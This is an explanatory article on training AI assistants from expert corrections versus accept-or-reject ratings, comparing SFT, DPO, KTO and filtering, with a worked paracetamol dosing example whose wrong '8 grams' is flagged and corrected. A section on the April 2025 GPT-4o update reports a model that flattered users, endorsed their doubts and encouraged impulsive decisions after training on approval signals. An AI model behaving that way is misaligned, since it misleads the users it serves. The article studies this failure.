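# Expert corrections and accept-or-reject ratings as training data for AI assistants

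## What does it mean to correct a model's answer instead of rating it?

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT partly on people's ratings and corrections of their answers. A reviewer who rates an answer judges it without changing the text, while one who corrects it edits the text to fix what is wrong. A correction contains much more information than a rating but takes longer, which matters when the reviewer is a doctor or lawyer who charges by the hour. The extra information may not justify the extra time, because a training method may fail to use it and a reviewer who rewrites an answer can make it worse.

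### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model handles text as tokens: whole words, pieces of words, numbers and punctuation marks, all from a fixed vocabulary. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, for instance, worked with a translation model whose vocabulary held about 30,000 such pieces. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps (the bar means "given"):

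P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Training changes these probabilities, whatever form of feedback it starts from.

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, adjusting it to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model that has only been pretrained may respond to "How much paracetamol can I take in a day?" with three more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. It can also produce a sound answer, but pretraining doesn't specifically train it to prefer one.

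Human feedback enters at this point in two ways. People can write good answers themselves, which developers use for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training that raises the probability of each token of a target answer. Or people can judge answers the model has written, and training makes answers like the ones they rated well more likely. A correction can be used in both ways, because it supplies a text to imitate and implies a judgment of the answer it replaces.

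### Five forms of feedback

Accepting or rejecting a draft (a model's answer before anyone has reviewed it) is the least demanding way for an expert to review it. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training from human feedback, describes this yes-or-no verdict as the simplest form of rating, easy to collect and interpret. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products collect the same kind of verdict from ordinary users.

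Choosing between two answers requires slightly more from the expert, who reads two drafts for one prompt and picks the better one. The result is a preference pair, which is two answers with one labelled better. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice is often hard because one long answer seldom beats another in every respect, and that after weighing them the expert has supplied only one bit of information. Scores and longer rankings add some detail, but *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, notes that they still don't show exactly what was wrong with the output.

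With span marks, the expert highlights particular words or phrases in the draft and labels them, for example as "wrong" or "good", sometimes with a reason. In the next form, editing, the expert revises the draft. The most laborious form is writing an answer from scratch, for which the expert sees only the prompt.

This order of effort is only rough. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), a study of long answers to questions, annotators needed about six minutes per question whether they marked errors or chose between answers, while writing an answer reportedly took 15. They presumably spent most of the six minutes reading. Editing a bad enough draft can also take as much effort as writing from scratch. Wang, Zeng and colleagues left drafts that most annotators had judged unhelpful out of *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset of feedback and edits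 from the chipmaker Nvidia, on the grounds that an editor would have to rewrite them entirely.

### One draft, several kinds of record

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. A user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and the model produces this draft, which contains a dangerous error:

> Paracetamol is a common medicine for pain and fever. An adult can take one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, and should wait at least four hours before the next dose. Do not take more than 8 grams in any 24 hours. Many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, so check the label.

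The draft has 60 tokens if each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one, though real systems would split "paracetamol" into several. A pharmacist who reviews it finds two faults. Token 42, the "8", should be "4", because the limit is eight 500 mg tablets, or 4 grams. The draft also has no warning about liver disease, so the pharmacist would add 12 tokens at the end, including the full stop: "People with liver disease should ask a doctor before taking it."

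| What the pharmacist does | What the data then hold about the dose | What the data then hold about the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the draft | One "no" for all 60 tokens | Nothing specific |
| Prefers a second draft that has "4" but also lacks the warning | The second draft is better, for some reason | Nothing, since neither draft has it |
| Marks the faulty span | Token 42 is wrong | Nothing |
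| Edits the draft | "4" in place of "8" | All 12 tokens, in their place |
| Writes an answer from scratch | "4", in a sentence of the pharmacist's own | A warning in the pharmacist's own words |

A rude or rambling answer would have received the same rejection. A single rejection doesn't show which of the answer's 60 tokens caused it, so a training method needs many ratings on many drafts before a pattern appears.

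The span mark shows that the dose is wrong but doesn't supply the right number. It is useless for the missing liver warning, because an omission has no token to highlight. Translators had the same problem when Kreutzer and colleagues had them mark errors in machine translations. They could not mark missing words or wrong word order, and some of them asked for a way to do so. A written comment can describe an omission. In the annotation scheme of CH-Wang and colleagues, people could attach reasons and free text to a highlighted span, so the pharmacist might highlight the last sentence and write that a liver warning should follow. Someone, or some model, would still have to write the warning.

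The revised response has 72 tokens, 59 of them unchanged from the draft. The 13 new tokens are the "4" and the 12-token warning. Of the three records, only the revised response covers both faults and includes the fix for each.

A correction also contains most of the information that lighter forms of feedback would have given. A program can recover the span mark by comparing the draft with the revised response and finding the replaced token. The two texts also form a preference pair, so *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) classifies editing as a special case of comparison. A "no" can't be converted into a correction, because it doesn't contain the 12 tokens of the warning.

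Reducing marks or corrections to a single score loses a lot of information. To compare the two on one scale, Kreutzer and colleagues used the share of words marked as wrong or changed. On that scale, the pharmacist's single mark makes the paracetamol draft about 98% right, although the draft allows double the safe maximum dose.

However, a revised response doesn't record why the pharmacist made each change. The 13 new tokens all look alike in the data, even if the pharmacist thought the dose was urgent and the warning only advisable. A change made purely for taste, such as replacing "remedies" with "medicines", would also look like a correction. The 59 unchanged tokens are ambiguous too, because the pharmacist may have checked the four-hour interval or may have looked only at the number.

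### Post-editing and InstructGPT

People were correcting machine output long before chatbots. In post-editing, a translator corrects a machine translation. By 2020, Kreutzer and colleagues called the studies of its process and effort too numerous to list. Each corrected sentence can also be used as training data. The standard method treats it as a reference answer, meaning text that counts as correct, and trains the system on it as if a translator had written it from scratch. Span marks came later and were less widely adopted. Researchers had mostly simulated them by comparing machine translations with independent human ones and flagging the differences, until Kreutzer and colleagues asked ten people, most of them translation students, to mark and correct German versions of TED talks. Correcting a sentence took them about five times as long as marking it.

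Chat assistants were trained differently. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model family that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022, in three steps, starting from the pretrained model GPT-3.

1. Contractors wrote demonstrations, which are answers from scratch, for about 13,000 training prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them with SFT. Most of the prompts came from the contractors themselves. The demonstrations were short: for the contractors' own prompts the median was 18 tokens, a quarter of the length of the revised paracetamol answer.
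2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs from best to worst. A ranking of four contains six preference pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this step yielded far more pairs than prompts. OpenAI used them to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number.
3. The fine-tuned model then answered about 31,000 customer prompts for which no human labels existed. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO) shifted the model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

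The reward model learns from each pair by minimising

−log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A lead of one point in score corresponds to a 73% chance that a contractor prefers that answer, and a lead of zero to an even chance. The absolute scores mean nothing by themselves; only differences enter the formula.

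Much later work followed this pipeline because of its results. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training on demonstrations alone helped, and the ranking and reinforcement steps helped further. The judges were largely the people whose rankings had trained the model. That would be a serious weakness on its own, but Ouyang and colleagues also asked a separate group, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

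InstructGPT was trained on example answers to imitate and on rankings of model answers, but contractors produced these in separate tasks, and no step involved editing a model's answer. A contractor who noticed a wrong dose while ranking could place that answer lower but could not enter the correct dose.

HelpSteer3 combined written comments and edits on a fairly large scale, covering 14,461 drafts. Wang and colleagues had several annotators write comments of 50 to 250 words on each draft, then had a different pool of annotators edit the draft based on those comments. Nvidia used the edited drafts mainly to train separate models that criticise and edit another model's answers while it is in use, so HelpSteer3 is better evidence on how to collect corrections than on how they affect an assistant trained on them.

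### Who counts as an expert

OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT were not specialists. The screening test measured things like how well candidates recognised sensitive content and how closely their rankings agreed with those of OpenAI's researchers. Those skills are probably enough to judge a story about a bear at the beach, one of the sample prompts, but they are not enough to judge the paracetamol draft, which reads well and has the tone of a leaflet. A careful reader with no training in pharmacy has no reason to question the "8", and even less reason to notice that a warning is missing.

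Training on graded answers seems to have fallen short across the industry. The Verge and New York Magazine reported in a 2026 feature, quoted at length in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, that this training had produced chatbots that were good at sounding smart but still too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis, so the laboratories began paying professionals to define good work. LIRNEasia's *The shift in AI data work from gig platforms to professional expertise* (2025) gives a compatible reason, which is that fine-tuning targets particular domains, such as mathematics, coding or medical diagnosis, and requires data from people who know them.

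Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages over $130 each. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, once a job site for graduates, has reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualised revenue from AI training.

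"Expert" covers a wide range of people. For science and coding prompts, Wang and colleagues required relevant qualifications, such as an undergraduate degree in a related field or experience as a software engineer. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes recruiters looking for bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some at hundreds of dollars an hour. The data company Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators, and one job advertisement in the beSpacific extract sought experts in the humour of North American teenagers. In each case, the expert has training or work experience in the subject of the prompt, so a pharmacist who is an expert on the paracetamol draft is a lay reader of a draft about tax.

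Press accounts suggest that these specialists mostly grade answers or write their own, rather than edit drafts. The lawyers and doctors Hornstein and Weinberg mention grade answers. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, an ideal response to each, and then a checklist of the criteria that made the response ideal.

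## What does a model learn from a correction, and what from a rating?

Whether a model learns more from a correction or from a rating depends largely on how often it writes an acceptable answer without help. An expert can quickly pick out the good drafts if half of them are acceptable, but if only one in fifty is, writing the answer may be faster than reading through the bad drafts to find it.

### Training on a correction

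Let π(y | x) be the probability the model assigns to answer y given prompt x. Training adjusts the model to minimize a number called the loss, and each form of feedback has its own loss.

Developers usually treat a revised response as a target for SFT. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, a study of corrected machine translations, use the standard SFT loss:

−[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

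Here y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the revised response. A token that already had a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, and the less probable a token was, the more it adds.

The loss for the revised paracetamol answer has 72 terms, one per token, and 59 of them train the model on text that needed no correction. The formula does not mark the "4" as the token that makes the answer safe. Each of the 59 terms is probably small, because the model wrote those tokens itself and must have given most of them a high probability. Suppose it gave 90% to each unchanged token, 30% to each token of the new liver warning and 20% to the "4". The loss would then be about 22, with 6 from the unchanged tokens, 14 from the warning and only 1.6 from the dose.

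The "8" doesn't appear in the formula. Training lowers its probability indirectly, because the probabilities at that position have to add up to 1 and the "4" now takes a larger share. But the faulty draft as a whole can become more probable, since it shares its other 59 tokens with the revised response. If each of those went from 90% to 92% while the "8" fell from 70% to 40%, the whole draft would become about twice as probable.

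Berger and colleagues observed this effect when they fine-tuned a language model on human corrections of machine translations from English into German and Russian. The uncorrected translations also became more probable, although the model had never trained on them, and in Russian their probability rose more than that of the corrections. Fine-tuning still raised automatic quality scores in both languages.

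Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training on preference pairs, uses the draft as well as the revision. It compares the model with π_ref, a frozen copy from before this round of training. For any answer y, let

r(y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

This is zero at the start, positive once the answer has become more probable than it was, and negative once it has become less probable. The DPO loss for a corrected draft is

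−log σ(β × [r(revised response) − r(draft)])

where σ is again the logistic function and β is a setting that controls how far the model drifts from the frozen copy. It is the same formula that OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model, with β × r in place of the score, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

The 41 tokens before the "8" are identical in the two paracetamol answers, so their contributions to the two values of r cancel exactly, and only the dose and the text after it affect the difference. The loss depends only on this difference, so training can lower the loss while making both answers less probable. Berger and colleagues saw this happen with a close relative of DPO. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) also points out that these pairs are unusual because a person wrote one of the answers, whereas both typically come from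 the model in ordinary preference data.

### Training on ratings

The simplest way to train on accept-or-reject ratings is to throw the rejected drafts away and run SFT on the rest. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe the usual procedure, rejection sampling fine-tuning. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the ones that pass, and trains the model to maximise

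Σ log π(y | x)

where the sum runs over the accepted prompt–answer pairs. Up to a minus sign this is the SFT loss again, with the model's own drafts in place of the expert's text. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), the general idea of rejection sampling goes back to John von Neumann in 1951.

An accepted draft enters the training data whole, including any clumsy or mistaken step the reviewer let pass. More recent methods are more selective. *ROSS* (2026) trains only on the useful parts of a successful attempt, and it cites RIFT, a method that gives unsuccessful attempts a different weight instead of discarding them.

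Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a loss that uses both kinds of verdict and doesn't need pairs. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With r as in DPO, the loss for each draft is

- λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] if the reviewer accepted it
- λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] if the reviewer rejected it

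The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers the model would now give, which the software estimates roughly in practice. The loss is lower when an accepted draft's probability has grown by more than this average, or a rejected draft's by less. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much acceptances (D for "desirable") and rejections (U for "undesirable") count, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. Where the curve is flat, a draft hardly affects training, so verdicts that conflict strongly with the model's probabilities tend to have little effect under KTO. This helps when the verdict is a mistake, but KTO can also learn too little from correct verdicts that are hard to learn from.

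Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they could discard up to 90% of the desirable examples and still do better than DPO. They mostly made their yes-or-no labels by splitting existing preference pairs, so the experiments are weaker evidence about verdicts that people gave one draft at a time. Later work has extended KTO, for instance to language models that don't write from left to right (*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, 2025).

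KTO can in principle learn from a reviewer who rejects almost everything, but each accepted draft must then be weighted far more heavily than a rejected one. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the accepted drafts between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the rejected ones. At an acceptance rate of 2%, there are 49 rejections for every acceptance, so each accepted draft would need 49 to 74 times the weight of a rejected one. The researchers tested ratios only up to ten rejections per acceptance.

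### Filtering reweights what the model already writes

Suppose an expert accepts answer y with probability a(x, y). The accepted answers then have the distribution

accepted(y | x) = π(y | x) × a(x, y) / c

where c is the overall acceptance rate. Zhong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *BRiTE*, derive this distribution as the target of rejection sampling methods. The first factor is the model's own probability, so an answer has to be something the model writes before an expert can accept it.

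Suppose 98% of a model's answers to the paracetamol question give the wrong dose, 1.5% are correct and brief, and 0.5% are correct and include the liver warning. If the expert accepts every correct answer and nothing else, 75% of the accepted answers will be brief and 25% will include the warning. Filtering makes both kinds 50 times more common without changing the ratio between them. If none of the model's answers mention that people under 50 kg may need a lower dose, none of the accepted answers will either, however many drafts the expert reads.

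*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

Real training is less constrained than the idealised argument assumes. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible answer, and learning from one prompt can change its answers to others, so accepted answers about ibuprofen might improve its answers about paracetamol. To see how much this matters, Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Their main comparisons allowed at least a thousand attempts per question. One small model, trained for unusually long, solved 48 questions that its predecessor never solved, but no longer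 solved 175 that its predecessor had. Both versions solved another 2,388. Under the idealised argument there would be no losses, so training seems to narrow the model's range further than reweighting alone would.

The same training made the model far more reliable within that range. On a hard graph-colouring task, its success rate on the first try rose from 12% to 96%, though the earlier version could also solve every question given 2,048 tries at each. This improvement matters a great deal to a user, who normally sees one answer, even if the model only learned to do consistently what it could already do occasionally.

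A correction doesn't have this limit. The pharmacist can write an answer that the model would produce once in a million attempts, and it enters the training data as easily as a common one. Wu and colleagues found some indirect evidence that SFT extends a model's range and reinforcement learning doesn't. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method on the same set of mathematics problems. SFT maintained or increased the share of questions the model could solve within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved more questions with one attempt (41% against 36%), but the SFT model solved more with 256 (67% against 55%). The experiment didn't use expert corrections, and problems with a checkable answer are a special case.

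### What an accepted answer costs

The acceptance rate also determines the price of a good answer. If an expert accepts 2% of drafts, finding one acceptable answer takes 50 ratings on average. Most of those ratings tell the developer very little, because the expert almost always says no. In information theory, the average content of a yes-or-no verdict is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

where p is the acceptance rate. It reaches its maximum of one bit when the two verdicts are equally likely, and at 2% it is only 0.14 bits.

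Suppose that a rating takes one minute and a rewrite takes ten:

| Acceptance rate | Bits per rating | Minutes of rating per accepted answer | Minutes per rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 5 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 | 10 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |

Rewriting takes less time per usable answer when the acceptance rate is below 10%. This break-even rate is the time for a rating divided by the time for a rewrite. The times in this table are invented, and the threshold is sensitive to them. In the study of long answers, where judging took about six minutes and writing reportedly took 15, the threshold would be 40%. The calculation assumes that accepted drafts and rewritten ones are equally useful for training, and that rejected drafts are of no use.

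An average acceptance rate can hide large differences between prompts. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) describes a project in which models had to reach verdicts and support them with evidence. A large model's first answer was acceptable in 82% of 7,191 cases. Eight more samples for each of the 1,283 failures produced an acceptable answer in only 245 of them, or about 42 samples per success. If every case had been equally hard, a few more samples would have been enough for nearly all of them. The failures were instead concentrated in a group of hard cases, which are presumably the kind developers hire experts for.

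Repeated sampling eventually produced at least one acceptable answer for 96.5% of the cases, after 75,334 samples, some of them from a second model. A program checked the samples. An expert who spent a minute on each would have needed more than 1,250 hours.

*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a project on ranking recommendations, reports that eight samples per prompt yielded an acceptable answer for only 32% of prompts. A model more than four times larger did no better, and the share fell sharply as the lists to be ranked grew longer. Fine-tuning the smaller model on the accepted answers barely changed its test score (0.223 against 0.225). This is roughly what one would expect if keeping only acceptable answers mostly selected prompts the model could already handle.

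### The case for ratings

These calculations favour corrections when the model is usually wrong, but they leave out some advantages of ratings. One is that ratings apply to on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained.

*Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a beginner's programming exercise, a Python function that adds two lists. The dataset's reference answer and the model's solution do the same thing but use different variable names and layout. The model gave its own version a log probability of −36.64 and the reference answer one of −84.32, which makes its own version about 5 × 10²⁰ times more probable. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer would have to close much of that gap, although none of the differences affects whether the code works.

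Gupta and colleagues therefore trained the model on its own answer wherever that was right. Where it was wrong, they had the model paraphrase the reference answer, and used the original wording only if the paraphrase was wrong too. This beat SFT on the reference answers alone on all three tasks they tried:

- school mathematics, 56.9% against 53.4%
- Python programming, 39.4% against 32.8%
- reading comprehension, 67.1% against 60.0%

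SFT on the reference answers left the model worse at reading comprehension than it was before training (64.7%). The model also lost less of its general ability with the mixed method, which resembles how an expert accepts good drafts and corrects the rest.

A revised response is partly the model's text and partly someone else's. Most of the pharmacist's version is still in the model's words. The model would likely assign a much lower probability to an answer written from scratch, even one that gave the same advice.

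On-policy data is not automatically better, though. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target.

The model solved 55% of puzzles after training on its own correct first attempts, 62% after training on correct solutions from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and 63% after training on correct revisions of its own attempts. Revision seems to have provided something that filtering the first attempts could not, although the model made the revisions itself, without an expert.

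Judging can also be easier than writing. A doctor may see at once that an explanation is clear enough for a patient but be unable to write one as clear, and some experts write worse than the model. Verdicts alone can make training much more effective. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on 1,181 of its own attempts at long tasks, filtered to keep only good ones, and it averaged 0.421 across several benchmarks. When they used the same number of unfiltered attempts, the average was 0.205 and the model lost abilities it had before the training.

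Rejected drafts are also useful, because they contain the mistakes this particular model makes. The benefit was small when Xiong and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. A refined version of SFT on accepted answers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 23.6% to 56.1%, while GRPO, the best-known method that also learns from wrong answers, reached 56.3%. Training on accepted answers alone improved the model faster at first, but its answers quickly lost variety and GRPO eventually overtook this method.

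Rejections lowered performance when the training included prompts for which every sampled answer was wrong. A rejection makes a bad answer less likely without showing which answer should become more likely, so after the pharmacist rejects "8 grams", the model may say "6 grams" more often. Corrections are also most useful on prompts where the model always fails.

### Human-written answers against filtered drafts

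Zhong and colleagues compared the two kinds of training data directly. They fine-tuned four models on solutions that people had written to about 7,500 problems from each of two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level). For comparison, they sampled 30 solutions per problem from each model and fine-tuned it on one that reached the right answer. These are the percentages of test problems solved, with GSM8K first and MATH second:

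| Model | Before training | Human-written solutions | Accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.8 / 9.8 | 52.8 / 13.6 | 47.7 / 10.3 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 49.0 / 18.8 | 57.5 / 19.6 | 58.4 / 18.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.2 / 28.3 | 72.6 / 27.1 | 79.5 / 28.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.3 / 37.3 | 80.1 / 41.5 | 87.6 / 47.5 |

Human solutions helped the weakest model most, and worked clearly better for it than its own accepted drafts. The two strongest models did better with their own accepted drafts on both datasets, and the human solutions made Llama-3 worse than before. This fits the reweighting argument, since a stronger model has more good solutions to select from. The style of the human solutions may also matter, because a model that has already learned to write out its reasoning in detail could lose some of that by imitating terser solutions.

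On programming tasks, training on accepted drafts worked better than training on human-written code on one benchmark. On the other, the two tied on the hard problems, and human-written code did slightly better on the full set.

All of the filtering in these experiments was automatic, so developers can use it on a huge scale where a program can check the answer. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents that act in the physical world, reports sampling four attempts per question and ending up with about a million accepted examples. An expert who has to read every draft can't work at anything like that scale. None of these experiments used an expert's revisions of the model's own drafts. Such revisions might avoid some of the trouble that human solutions caused for Llama-3.

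### When approval misleads

The factor a(x, y) in the reweighting formula is the chance that a reviewer approves of an answer, not the chance that the answer is good, so training favours whatever reviewers approve of. Suppose flattering and plain versions of an answer start out equally common, and users approve of 60% of the flattering ones and 40% of the plain ones. After one round of filtering, 60% of the answers are flattering. After five rounds, 88% are, even though users have only a mild preference for flattery.

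OpenAI ran into a problem of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

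OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and the update had added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company said this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward flattery, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

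OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The release process had no test for flattery, and the other tests looked good. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It therefore had the same bias as the training signal and was very unlikely to expose that bias. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

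OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and its account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The raters were also ordinary users rather than experts. A pharmacist would presumably reject a flattering answer with the wrong dose, but might still prefer a confident, polite draft to a blunt one when both are correct. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the pharmacist liked the draft for its accuracy, confidence or politeness. If the pharmacist instead edited the blunt draft to make it more polite, a developer could see the added words and decide whether to train on them.

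## How reliable are experts' corrections and ratings?

Training treats a revised response as correct, including any errors the editor missed or added. Ratings contain errors too, but a developer can ask several people to rate the same draft and see how often they agree. Edits are harder to check this way, because two good editors may fix the same fault in different words.

### How Nvidia collected its edits

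More than 7,000 people from over 80 countries worked on HelpSteer3, Nvidia's dataset of comments and edits. Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators comment on each draft, then kept the three comments that agreed most closely on how helpful it was. They chose this rule because a lone dissenter, such as someone who found a draft slightly helpful when four others found it perfect, was usually mistaken. The rule is probably sensible for everyday questions but risky for specialist ones. If four lay readers approved of the paracetamol draft and one pharmacist objected to the dose, the rule would discard the pharmacist's comment.

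Before a separate pool of editors revised the HelpSteer3 drafts, the researchers excluded the unhelpful ones and those that most annotators found perfect, because an editor couldn't meaningfully improve the latter. The 14,461 edited drafts therefore come from the middle of the quality range, and at least one commenter had already found something to improve in each. An editor who receives a draft without comments has to find the faults first, so HelpSteer3 provides little evidence of how often editors overlook them.

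Early in the project, editors often ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues called the results "bad edits" and sent the drafts back for a second attempt. For 3,274 drafts, they had both a bad edit and a good one that followed the comments. The originals averaged about 1,717 characters. Bad edits shortened them by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by about 33. The researchers attribute this to deleting text being easier than writing it. Individual edits varied far more than these averages (the standard deviations were 804 and 727 characters), so a developer couldn't identify the bad edits by length alone.

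"Bad" here means that an edit went beyond the comments, which didn't always make the answer worse. In the researchers' example, a user typed "Tourism marriage", the model explained destination weddings, and a commenter objected to one generic item in the model's list. The good edit only deletes that item. The bad edit also deletes an item about the local economy that nobody had criticised, and adds that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad. Deleting the item on the economy looks like over-editing, meaning a change to something already adequate, but some readers would find the added advice useful.

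Still, when the researchers inspected a sample of cases where commenters and editors disagreed, the commenters were right much more often. The researchers suspected that editors had a reason to overlook problems that required a lot of rewriting, because they, unlike the commenters, would have to do it.

A model trained on the edits also learned to leave some faulty drafts unchanged. Nvidia used SFT to train it to produce the human revision when given the prompt, the draft and the comments. The model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear faults. The human editors had never done this. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the SFT loss. Editors keep most of a draft's tokens, so a model that copies the draft gets most of the target right. For the paracetamol draft, copying would supply 59 of the 72 tokens in the revised response.

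Nvidia then trained a reward model to score good edits above both bad edits and unchanged drafts. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the copying stopped. An ordinary assistant can't take the shortcut of copying a draft, because it answers the prompt without seeing one.

### Anchoring in professional editing

People who edit a draft tend to keep what it says, including its errors. This is called anchoring. Doctors' replies to patients are a good place to study it because some hospitals already use language models to draft them.

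*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in Boston in which six radiation oncologists answered invented messages from cancer patients, then edited replies drafted by GPT-4. Each doctor handled 26 of the 100 cases. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Two other doctors sorted the replies' content into ten categories. The drafts told patients to come in for an examination less often than the doctors' own replies did, and more often explained the condition or gave advice on self-care. In these categories, the edited replies were close to the drafts (the difference was not statistically significant) and clearly different from the doctors' own replies.

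The doctors also agreed with each other more when they edited. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa (κ) is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. If two pharmacists each accept half of all drafts, they would agree on 50% by chance, so agreement on 80% gives a κ of 0.6. The oncologists' κ for the content of their replies was 0.10 when they wrote the replies themselves and 0.52 when they edited drafts.

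Much of the increase in similarity presumably comes from the shared draft, but a developer who saw only the edited replies might conclude that the doctors had reached similar views independently. Some of this may be harmless, since a busy doctor might be glad to keep a sound explanation that would have taken too long to write. But Chen and colleagues were concerned that the doctors had adopted GPT-4's assessment of the case instead of using the draft to express their own. The doctors judged that an unedited draft risked severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments and death in one, mostly because GPT-4 had misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the case was.

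Chen and colleagues compared the content of replies but did not count how many errors remained after editing. Biro and colleagues counted these errors in a 2025 simulation, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians failed to fix two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed the problem in each faulty draft, and only one fixed all four. In a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

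If a developer collected training data under these conditions, 22% of the drafts would be faulty, and about 15% of the responses would still be faulty after revision. SFT on those responses would make the model more likely to repeat the remaining errors, which a doctor had approved. The two-thirds figure comes from only four faulty drafts, though, and would probably change a lot if the errors were easier or harder to spot.

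Reviewers do much better on some tasks. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments. A misheard word often looks odd in its sentence, and a doctor who attended the appointment can remember what the patient said. An expert who corrects a chatbot's answer has neither advantage if the error is a plausible number such as "8 grams". The paper also notes that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. The missing liver warning is an example.

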